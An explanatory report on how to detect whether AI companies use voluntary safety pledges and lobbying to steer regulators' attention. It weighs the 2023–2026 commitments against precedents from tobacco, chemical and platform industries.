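# Detecting agenda-steering in voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

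## What agenda-steering is, and what AI companies have pledged

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed a series of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct that no law requires them to make or keep. Over the same period, they have lobbied the governments that may regulate them. Some researchers suspect that companies use the commitments and the lobbying together for agenda-steering, which is conduct by a company or industry that moves regulators' attention toward some risks or remedies and away from others, to its own advantage. Agenda-steering is hard to detect because sincere worry about a danger, or pressure from a government, can leave much the same evidence as commercial interest.

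The first large pledge illustrates the difficulty. In July 2023 a group of leading companies agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test whether new models could help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help a hacker, or copy themselves. They also promised work on bias, privacy and the protection of children. The text does not mention fraud, job losses or the use of copyrighted work to train models. The only intellectual property it mentions is the companies' own, which includes the unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) that they promised to guard as core intellectual property.

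Copyright claims might cost these companies a great deal, which gives them a motive to keep the subject out of the commitments, but the omission of copyright and fraud has other possible explanations. Existing laws and courts already dealt with both, and the White House convened the talks and may have chosen the topics itself. Bias also appears in three of the eight promises, which would be strange if the companies had wanted to talk only about weapons and hacking. One detail does suggest company influence. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials held a meeting on cybersecurity threats in 2023 because the companies asked for one. However, the government would probably have considered hacking a problem without their request.

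Officials sometimes openly limit a summit's scope themselves. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction, for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, focused on misuse of AI by bad actors and loss of control over advanced systems. It said that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies were working on other harms. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the narrow scope as the UK government's deliberate choice. It would therefore be wrong to blame companies for the topics missing from that summit unless they had influenced the officials beforehand, which a list of topics cannot show.

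### Steering, lobbying, capture and broken promises

Agenda-steering means that a company did something, that its action shifted regulators' attention, and that the company gained from the shift. Each of these three parts needs its own evidence. If the action didn't shift regulators' attention, it was at most an attempt at agenda-steering.

Ordinary lobbying asks officials for a particular decision on a question they are already considering. For example, some policy experts interviewed about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described companies pressing the European Union to raise the amount of computing power above which a model would count as advanced, which is lobbying over the terms of a bill. Agenda-steering happens earlier and influences which questions officials consider, although one lobbyist can easily do both in the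 same conversation.

Regulatory capture is an outcome in which industry's actions have directed regulation away from the public interest and toward industry's own. Wei and colleagues require both the bad outcome and the industry influence behind it. They list 15 mechanisms that can lead to capture, including campaign donations and the "revolving door" through which staff move between government and industry. Steering can therefore happen without capture, for instance if a company drew officials' attention to a danger that deserved it anyway and the public benefited. Capture can also happen without steering, as when an official who hopes for an industry job is lenient with a potential employer. Some scholars define capture more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies the term to any process by which special interests affect state intervention.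 Under that definition, all successful steering of regulators would be capture. The narrower definition is more useful here because it allows us to find that a company influenced policy without doing harm.

Agenda-steering is also different from breaking a promise, because a company can keep every promise it makes and still steer the agenda by choosing which promises to make. Researchers have scored companies' later conduct against the 2023 commitments, but even a perfect score would not rule out steering.

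### Power over what comes up for decision

Political scientists had worked out the basic idea of agenda-steering by the early 1960s. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that political institutions take up some conflicts and leave others out, so whoever decides what the argument is about has a good deal of power. Scholars at the time often studied power by looking at who won contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method catches only half of it, because people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that do not threaten them. A group that keeps a subject out of debate may therefore be more powerful than one that wins a dispute over it.

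The idea is persuasive but hard to test. Unlike a vote, an issue that nobody raises leaves no record, and most such issues go unraised for mundane reasons. To call a silence an exercise of power, a researcher needs independent grounds for expecting someone to have raised the issue.

Agenda-setting generally means the process by which some problems come to be treated as matters for government action and others do not. Journalists, campaigners and disasters all influence this process. Wei and colleagues, who cite Bachrach and Baratz, use the term more narrowly, for cases in which industry stresses or plays down certain views, sets priorities or frames problems in its own favour. That is close to what this report means by agenda-steering.

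AI companies can gain this kind of power unusually easily. *Law Proofing the Future* cites rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the gap between what industry and regulators know. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise look for experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Officials then ask these companies what they should worry about, so the companies don't need to suppress a subject.

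### What a company can steer

Steering can affect which risks count, which remedy governments use, who sets the standard, and when action comes.

The choice of risks gets the most attention. One of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues described workshops and presentations at which companies tell policymakers which AI harms matter most. An AI ethics researcher complained that the heavy focus on generating text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. A common suspicion is that companies play up catastrophic risks (possible mass harms from advanced AI, such as biological weapons or loss of human control) to distract from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. In one example from the interviews, however, attention shifts from one present harm to another. Companies are said to treat demographic diversity in generated content as the main test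 of AI ethics, and to favour measures that draw attention away from effects on jobs and economic inequality.

A company may also accept that a risk is serious but steer how it is addressed. Interviewees reported that companies pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models, which can shift duties from the developer to the businesses that deploy its models. They also described companies steering talks into engineering detail, where industry has the data and civil society groups struggle to take part. Wei and colleagues fairly point out that technical discussion often improves regulation.

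Some interviewees also worried that the White House commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models, were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does, because this spares it new costs and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

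A more recent case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for a standard. In August 2026 the US government was drafting a framework for vetting frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies came to Washington to review the draft, and that the White House did not plan to make it public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported discontent among smaller developers. Companies could therefore review a standard for their own products that outsiders could not read, but the White House chose to keep it private, and taking part was voluntary.

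Delaying a rule can benefit a company as much as weakening it. Interviewees said that companies regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Pledges can also affect the timing of regulation. The companies that signed in 2023 intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Such promises could lead to a law or substitute for one. The White House presented them as a first step toward binding obligations. If companies used them to prevent or weaken the law, that would be forestalling, which means steering the timing or the remedy through self-regulation.

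### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September. Promises about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reported that Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, acknowledged that the agreements defined no recourse against a company that fell short, but said the government would use every lever it had.

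In October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) governments issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The governments invited developers to follow it, but companies did not sign it, unlike the White House commitments. The code carries no penalty for developers that ignore it.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider membership. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. It also records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to write and publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its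 most capable models. The central promise, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests such models, is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. Each company picks its own thresholds, and METR describes the commitments as voluntary, so a signatory that sets a lax threshold or never publishes a framework mainly risks embarrassment.

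It is not obvious who wrote the Seoul commitments. The UK government published them as official guidance, but AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classed them as a private-sector proposal, though a second editor had yet to check the entry's summary. This uncertainty makes steering harder to detect, because a missing risk means something different if a civil servant, rather than a company, left it out.

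The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission confirmed in August 2025, is the only one of these pledges that relies directly on a statute. Thirteen independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

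A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the AI Act, the law behind it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells such companies to demonstrate compliance by other means. xAI signed only part of the code and left out copyright, but the law's copyright duties still apply to it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could begin enforcement, including demands for information and model recalls. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave companies a practical reason to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company may therefore have signed because it agreed with the code, wanted lighter treatment or was under pressure.

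OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the latest pledge, a one-page document, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It deals mainly with internal controls and independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

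Meta signed the commitments made in Washington in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Washington again in 2026, but declined to sign the EU code, the only one of the four backed by a law. This is consistent with wanting to steer governments toward voluntary remedies, but also with objecting only to particular terms in the EU code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four, so Meta's refusal does not reflect an industry-wide policy.

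### What the experts in the Wei study said

The accounts of workshops, favoured metrics and arms-race warnings come from 17 interviews, one of them with a group, that Wei held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, other researchers and a larger number of people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence is private and hard to quantify, which is a reasonable defence of the method.

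Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Yet most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although that is what most commentators on AI mean by capture. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic, arguing in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that the industry's control of narrative and regulation poses a significant threat to the rule of law.

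The figure of 15 out of 17 reflects what informed people outside the companies believed, not how far any regulator's attention moved or where it would have gone without the companies. Wei also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered most, so agenda-setting may have come up more often than it would have unprompted. The researchers found some participants through referrals, and in a field this small, the 15 who agreed may have been reading the same articles and talking to each other. The agenda-setting category also includes warnings about China and the promotion of default standards, so the count does not mean that 15 experts had watched a company swap one risk for another. The interviews took place before the Seoul summit, when the White House commitments were about six months old.

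## Signs of steering learned from tobacco, chemicals and online platforms

Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry trying to influence its regulators, because lawsuits in the United States forced the companies to release their internal files. Lawsuits also made public a much smaller set of chemical company files, while research on online platforms relies more on what the companies say in public. This difference matters when looking for signs of steering, because internal memos may record why a company did something, which public statements usually don't.

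### The 1954 promise to pay for research

In January 1954, after the press reported experiments on mice that linked smoking to cancer, US tobacco companies and growers' associations published *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business, and promised to help pay for research into tobacco and health. They said a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would run the research under a respected scientist, with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette industry.

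In their 1954 promise, the tobacco companies named no sum and no date. They did not commit to publishing the scientists' findings or say what they would do if smoking turned out to be dangerous. Even so, the promise looks generous, and a reader at the time would have had little reason to call it a trick.

Evidence that emerged later made the promise look much worse. Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company RJ Reynolds, had reviewed the research in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In a 1960 court case, Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of the committee's scientific board, testified that the committee had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

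Some tobacco executives may have been sincere at first. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to be proved false. Whether or not they were sincere, the companies advertised their support for research while much of the money went to other subjects. Anyone with a list of the grants could have spotted this without seeing private memos.

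### Youth programmes and the choice of a convenient risk

Tobacco companies did publicly worry about one danger, smoking by children, and from the 1980s they paid for programmes that were supposed to discourage it. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, concluded that the industry started these programmes to forestall laws restricting its activities. It then used them around the world to fight taxes, clean-air laws and limits on marketing.

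Internal documents give unusually direct evidence of this motive. *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (UCSF, 2002) describes an analysis of nearly 500 of them. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its youth programmes by whether legislatures introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and more laws that favoured the industry. In the mid-1980s, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, asked its lobbyists to rate such programmes as a legislative tool. The researchers found no document in which a company tried to measure whether fewer children smoked.

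These companies evaluated their programmes in great detail, but they measured the effect on public relations and legislation rather than whether the programmes worked. Failing to measure whether a programme works proves little by itself, because many sincere charities never check.

The content of the programmes also suited the tobacco companies. They presented smoking as a choice for adults and did not mention nicotine addiction, which made the customer's age the problem instead of the cigarette. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), a synthesis of research on tobacco lobbying, gives a similar example from Arizona, which in 1995 reduced the reach of its tobacco prevention programmes by limiting them to narrow groups such as young people and pregnant women. The industry's youth campaigns are the closest precedent for what critics suspect AI companies of doing. Youth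 smoking was a real harm that officials and parents cared about, and the industry could campaign against it without threatening most of its sales.

Timing is another clue. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the tobacco industry introduced a campaign, supposedly to help parents keep their children from smoking, in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people. Doctors and legislators endorsed the campaign. But the same public anger can produce both a bill and a pledge, so an investigator would want to know whether the industry also ran the campaign in states where no bill was pending.

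The programmes do not seem to have helped children. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2012 that they had shown no impact on how many young people smoked or started smoking, according to a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The programmes were still useful to the companies in court. Melanie Wakefield and her colleagues studied transcripts from 29 tobacco lawsuits between 1992 and 2002 and found that industry witnesses presented themselves as greatly concerned about youth smoking.

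### British American Tobacco and the rules for weighing risk

A company can also try to change the procedure officials use to decide which risks deserve a law. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs one such campaign by British American Tobacco (BAT) in the European Union.

In the mid-1990s BAT feared bans on tobacco advertising and on smoking in public places. Its managers wanted the EU to carry out two sensible-sounding exercises before passing any law. A structured risk assessment would determine whether a hazard was serious enough to justify legislation, and a cost-benefit analysis would then compare the law's costs with its benefits. BAT knew that a duty to put figures on both might work in its favour, because advisers had told it that costs to business are often easier to quantify than benefits such as better health.

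A consultancy advised British American Tobacco (BAT) to lobby through a front organisation and to recruit other big companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a leading Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum on behalf of BAT and its allies. Companies including Bayer, Coca-Cola, Mars and Tesco joined the forum or came to its events. According to one document, the forum should define the principles for governing risk "rather than leave it to the decision-makers".

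In a 1997 protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam, EU governments told the European Commission to consult widely before proposing laws and to minimise the burdens of those laws on businesses and others. British American Tobacco (BAT) called this an "important victory" in an internal document. The next year, BAT helped to organise and pay for a conference on risk assessment. The British government was the official sponsor, and BAT's role was well hidden.

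Smith and colleagues reviewed almost 6,800 documents, judged 714 of them relevant, and conducted 16 interviews. The European Commission staff they interviewed knew nothing of any tobacco industry role. David Byrne, health commissioner from 1999 to 2004, said he would be "absolutely astonished" to learn that the think tank had been advocating for tobacco companies.

This is excellent evidence of what BAT wanted and did, but weaker evidence that it caused the treaty change. The main European employers' federation already supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995, and Smith and colleagues accept that the federation might have campaigned for it without BAT. The passages that BAT celebrated call for consultation and proportionate burdens, which is much milder than the binding requirement the company had sought. Managers who report a victory to their superiors also have some reason to exaggerate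 their part in it. I think Smith and colleagues rely too heavily on BAT's own account when they conclude that BAT and other large companies "fundamentally altered EU policymaking".

By 2010, tobacco companies had used complaints about impact assessments to delay EU laws, but apparently not to stop or seriously weaken them. Chemical companies had more success against REACH, an EU law that requires them to supply safety data on their products. The Commission hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which was already working for the German chemical industry, to estimate the law's cost. The firm's estimate was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative figures.

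### What the internal files add

Ulucanlar and colleagues drew on 65 papers about tobacco companies' attempts to influence taxes and marketing rules, and separated the companies' arguments from their actions. Together, the arguments predict the "policy dystopia" of the paper's title, in which a proposed law destroys jobs, enriches smugglers and fails to improve anyone's health. The companies often had other people deliver these arguments, including economists, people in law enforcement and concerned citizens. The researchers identified at least 15 organisations that posed as grassroots movements or otherwise fabricated public support.

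They also listed what the companies wanted: to defeat a policy, delay it, weaken it, make later laws harder to pass, overturn existing laws or avoid complying with them. Voluntary codes could serve several of these aims. In Uzbekistan in 1994, BAT replaced planned tobacco legislation with a voluntary advertising code. In Australia in 1992, the industry voluntarily adopted weak European health warnings to avoid stronger ones. An investigator can look for this pattern without access to private files by comparing a company's voluntary offer with the bill pending at the time.

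The model has a serious limitation as a detector because it describes how one guilty industry behaved, with no comparison group of honest companies. A firm that sincerely believes a law is foolish will also predict lost jobs, hire economists and look for allies. Ulucanlar and colleagues took their material from research on tobacco industry influence and began by rejecting the assumption that corporate political activity is honest and cooperative, which was reasonable given the industry's history. They add that many of the papers they used covered old events, some from the 1970s, and that most concerned rich regions.

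For tobacco, internal files often show whether companies intended to steer policy. Without the 1991 Philip Morris document, the youth programmes would look like weak but possibly well-meant charity. Someone leaked a few thousand industry documents to a researcher in 1994, and the industry's 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states released millions more (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). By 2016 the archive held more than 14 million documents and had supported over 800 research publications.

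Researchers who study AI companies have no archive on this scale, but they can still learn something from official records. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) examines a more recent lobbying campaign using 581 documents from freedom of information requests, 28 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and only 17 documents from the tobacco archive. Freedom of information requests give researchers access to records that governments hold, such as letters from companies and notes of meetings. These can show what a company asked for and when, but seldom what its managers said to each other about why.

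### Responsible Care and pledges without penalties

Evidence from the chemical industry is different because researchers could study how companies behaved after making a pledge. The trade association for US chemical makers created the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, dates its launch to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, found them only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

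This could be read as sincere reform or image repair, and was probably some of both. It also means a pledge is most likely to appear when the public is already alarmed and legislators are already interested. An industry's promises made while a law was possible are therefore, on their own, weak evidence of steering.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to spread good practice, because companies tend to copy their peers and want to meet shared standards. Critics expected companies to exploit a programme that had no explicit penalties. Their findings were closer to the critics' prediction. Opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful programme, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit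 sanctions.

Lenox later explained why. Customers, neighbours and politicians tend to judge the industry as a whole, so a company can benefit from the better reputation while other members do the expensive work. A company with a bad record may be especially eager to join, since it gains most from the group's reputation. Once it has joined, it may make less effort if nobody checks. A programme can therefore achieve very little even when the association running it is sincere and has no plan to mislead regulators.

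Lenox also said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member company could therefore have truthfully pointed to falling pollution after it signed, even though the pollution would have fallen anyway. A better way to judge a pledge is to compare companies that signed with similar ones that didn't. That is harder with AI, because few developers of comparable size stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments.

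The industry responded to the study by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later said that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, often have outsiders check compliance, and give members some way to revise the rules. A pledge without enforcement may therefore be an early version that members will strengthen. It becomes more suspicious if the companies resist every attempt to add penalties or outside checks, particularly if they also cite the pledge as a reason not to legislate.

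### PFAS and the things a company leaves out

PFAS are a large family of chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. They break down extremely slowly and build up in people's bodies. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006 with what scientific journals had published about the chemicals' toxicity. DuPont and 3M made most of the PFAS in question.

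By 1970, a DuPont employee had noted that the company's own laboratory found one of these chemicals to be "highly toxic when inhaled". In the early 1980s, DuPont looked at eight pregnancies among workers and learned that two of the babies had birth defects. The company moved female employees away from the chemical but told staff that this was a precaution and that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at DuPont. Gaber and colleagues found that research on these birth defects did not appear in the medical literature until more than 30 years after the company learned of them.

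The researchers searched the documents for six strategies that earlier work had found in industries such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals. They found four: influencing which questions scientists studied, suppressing unfavourable results, distorting public discussion and setting scientific standards. They did not find that DuPont and 3M had paid for favourable research or sent it directly to decision-makers. The two companies mostly withheld evidence, whereas the tobacco industry is famous for manufacturing doubt about evidence that was already public.

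In 1978, a DuPont doctor found elevated liver enzymes in workers near the chemical at nearly four times the rate among workers elsewhere. The company had the samples retested at two laboratories. Their results followed the same trend, but the laboratories used different cutoffs for abnormal results. DuPont chose the more permissive cutoff, then reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem. Something similar could easily happen in AI, because companies that signed the Seoul commitments choose their own thresholds for intolerable risk. An investigator would want to know whether a company set a threshold before or after it saw the test results.

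The 39 documents came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, and he had strong reason to gather the most damaging papers. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge the small number but expect further documents to strengthen their findings. That seems likely to me for the suppression of results, but less certain for the strategies they did not find. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025) is a larger effort that reviews the academic literature drawing on internal chemical company documents to identify corporate strategies across the sector.

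Without such files, silence is hard to use as a sign of steering. When a company never mentions a harm, an outsider cannot tell whether the company is hiding evidence, has found none or has never looked. Even the DuPont doctor had an innocent reason for caution in another review that year, when he noted that records from 31 employees were too few for a statistically valid result.

### Platforms, ethics and privacy

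Technology companies also influence regulation by building protective measures into their products, which tobacco companies largely could not do. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company avoid the cost of an existing law and those that help it influence future laws.

Yew and Judge give encrypted messaging as one example of avoidance. Meta promoted end-to-end encryption in Messenger as a matter of privacy, safety and security. The encryption also prevents the company from reading the messages, which can spare it the expense and embarrassment of answering government demands for them. Yew and Judge do not deny that encryption protects people, but they complain that regulators who hear only about privacy may overlook what else the technology does for the company. The complaint is fair, but a commercial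 benefit proves little, because almost anything a successful company does will benefit it in some way.

Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 account of "ethical AI" describes something closer to agenda-steering. As Yew and Judge summarise it, talk of regulation grew in 2018 during a string of scandals, and AI companies shifted the discussion toward voluntary principles, responsible practices and technical adjustments for bias and fairness. For instance, people began to discuss whether police should use "unbiased" facial recognition, a question that assumes police will use facial recognition. Ochigame argued that the new field of ethical AI was an attempt to shift regulators' attention from strict rules to self-governance.

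In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla likened the strategies of large technology companies to those of tobacco companies and warned of a threat to academic integrity. Birhane and colleagues, who draw on their work, note that technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on algorithmic harms and pay the salaries of many organisers and participants. Such funding does not by itself show steering, because a company that wanted good research on the harms of its products would also have to pay for it. Going by the tobacco cases, it is more useful to ask who chose the research topics and whether the scientists could publish unwelcome results.

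In 2019, Ochigame accused companies of talking about bias and fairness to escape regulation. Critics now more often accuse them of talking about catastrophic risks to escape regulation of bias and fairness. Both accusations could be right, since companies may change the subject as the threat of regulation changes. In that case, no particular topic can be a reliable sign of steering. Both accusations involve a preference for remedies that companies design and carry out themselves.

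Voluntary codes do not always prevent legislation. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the European Union's code of practice on disinformation in 2018, when no law backed it. In July 2025 it took effect as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and regulators can now use it in judging whether the largest platforms meet their legal duties. Dismissing the 2018 text as a way to avoid legislation would therefore have been at least partly wrong, although the platforms had some years under the voluntary version first.

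### Looking for the same signs in AI

The broadest search for these patterns in AI is a 2026 study by Birhane and colleagues. They listed 27 mechanisms through which companies might capture regulation, such as lobbying, revolving doors, misinterpreting laws and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common justification from companies and officials, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

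The figure of 249 counts what the researchers found in news stories, not separate acts of capture, so one event covered in two stories could be counted twice. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not seek to quantify the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether any mechanism affected regulation. One of the researchers also says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

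The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. The researchers took 25 articles from a deliberate selection of stories about regulation and capture that colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

The mechanisms were also hard to recognise. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label for which one of them still thought the evidence was too thin. The method is reasonable, but if trained researchers with a shared codebook disagree completely on about a third of the articles, a journalist or civil servant with a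 checklist will probably do no better.

The comparison with older industries is also somewhat circular. The researchers based their list partly on earlier work about tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, so the resemblance they found between AI companies and those industries is not very surprising. The study is most useful as a catalogue of conduct to look for. I don't think it supports the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency without separate evidence of what the conduct achieved.

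### Where the comparison with tobacco breaks down

AI companies often say that their products might be dangerous, and have pledged to test for the dangers and set limits on them. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, and none offered in 1954 to publish the level of lung cancer it would consider unacceptable.

This means investigators cannot rely on the most familiar sign of steering. The 27 mechanisms include undermining or hiding risks, but not exaggerating the dangers of one's own product. The closest is hyping technologies, which means promoting what AI can do without good evidence. A warning that a model is dangerously capable might count, since it also advertises the model. But the list was not designed to identify companies that use warnings of catastrophic risk as a distraction.

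Unlike denials, public warnings can frighten customers, invite lawsuits and give legislators a reason to act. It would be strange for a company that wanted only to be left alone to issue them. But it might do so if it expected the resulting rules to cover dangers it already tests for, or to burden smaller competitors more heavily. The tobacco industry's youth smoking programmes are a better guide here than its denials about cancer, because they show the industry expressing concern about one harm while fighting laws that would have reduced its sales.

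The state of the science differs too. Tobacco companies could publicly call the evidence inconclusive while some of their own scientists privately accepted it. AI companies also appeal to uncertainty. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also cite Casper and colleagues (2025), who compared calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. Amodei's argument resembles the tobacco companies', but the science of testing AI models really was young in 2024. To show that he was using a delaying tactic, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic privately thought the tests were good enough to legislate on.

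Finally, people investigating the tobacco industry knew fairly well how much harm each risk was doing, because doctors could count the deaths. They could say with confidence that a campaign about underage sales ignored most of the problem. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so there are no deaths to count, and an accusation that companies give it too much attention depends on a disputed judgement about how much it deserves.

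### The signs and their innocent doubles

The table lists the signs from these cases. All of them come from industries that researchers already had reason to distrust, so they don't show how often well-meaning companies do the same things.

| Sign to look for | Case and evidence | Innocent conduct that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A company promises research on a harm but pays for work on other subjects | Tobacco research committee: grants, testimony and internal files | Scientists choose basic research that may help later |
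| It measures a safety programme by the laws it avoids | Youth smoking programmes: internal documents | It tracks legislation routinely and finds the harm hard to measure |
| It campaigns on a narrow harm that leaves its main business alone | Youth smoking programmes: programme content and internal documents | The narrow group faces the greatest danger, or is the easiest to agree on |
| It offers a weaker voluntary measure while a law is pending | Tobacco codes in Uzbekistan and Australia: studies of industry conduct | Public alarm prompts both the bill and a sincere offer |
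| It pays for a seemingly independent group to make its case | BAT and the Brussels think tank: internal documents and interviews | It openly joins a group that already holds the same view |
| It seeks a procedure that counts its costs more fully than the public's benefits | BAT and EU impact assessment: internal documents and interviews | It wants officials to consider evidence before they legislate |
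| It resists penalties and outside checks on its pledge | Responsible Care: research on self-regulation without sanctions | It is still developing the programme, or the proposed checks are poor |
| It stays silent about a harm it knows of, or picks a lenient threshold after seeing results | PFAS: 39 documents from litigation | Early results are too uncertain to publish, or the first threshold was wrong |
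| It offers a technical fix when others propose limits on use | "Ethical AI": a critic's account of public debate | The fix works and would make the limits unnecessary |

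## State the claim so that evidence could refute it

Critics often say that AI companies use talk of catastrophe to distract regulators. Stated that loosely, the accusation is almost impossible to refute, because critics can say a company is changing the subject when it talks about catastrophic risks and polishing its image when it talks about bias. Testing the accusation requires deciding beforehand which findings would show that it is false.

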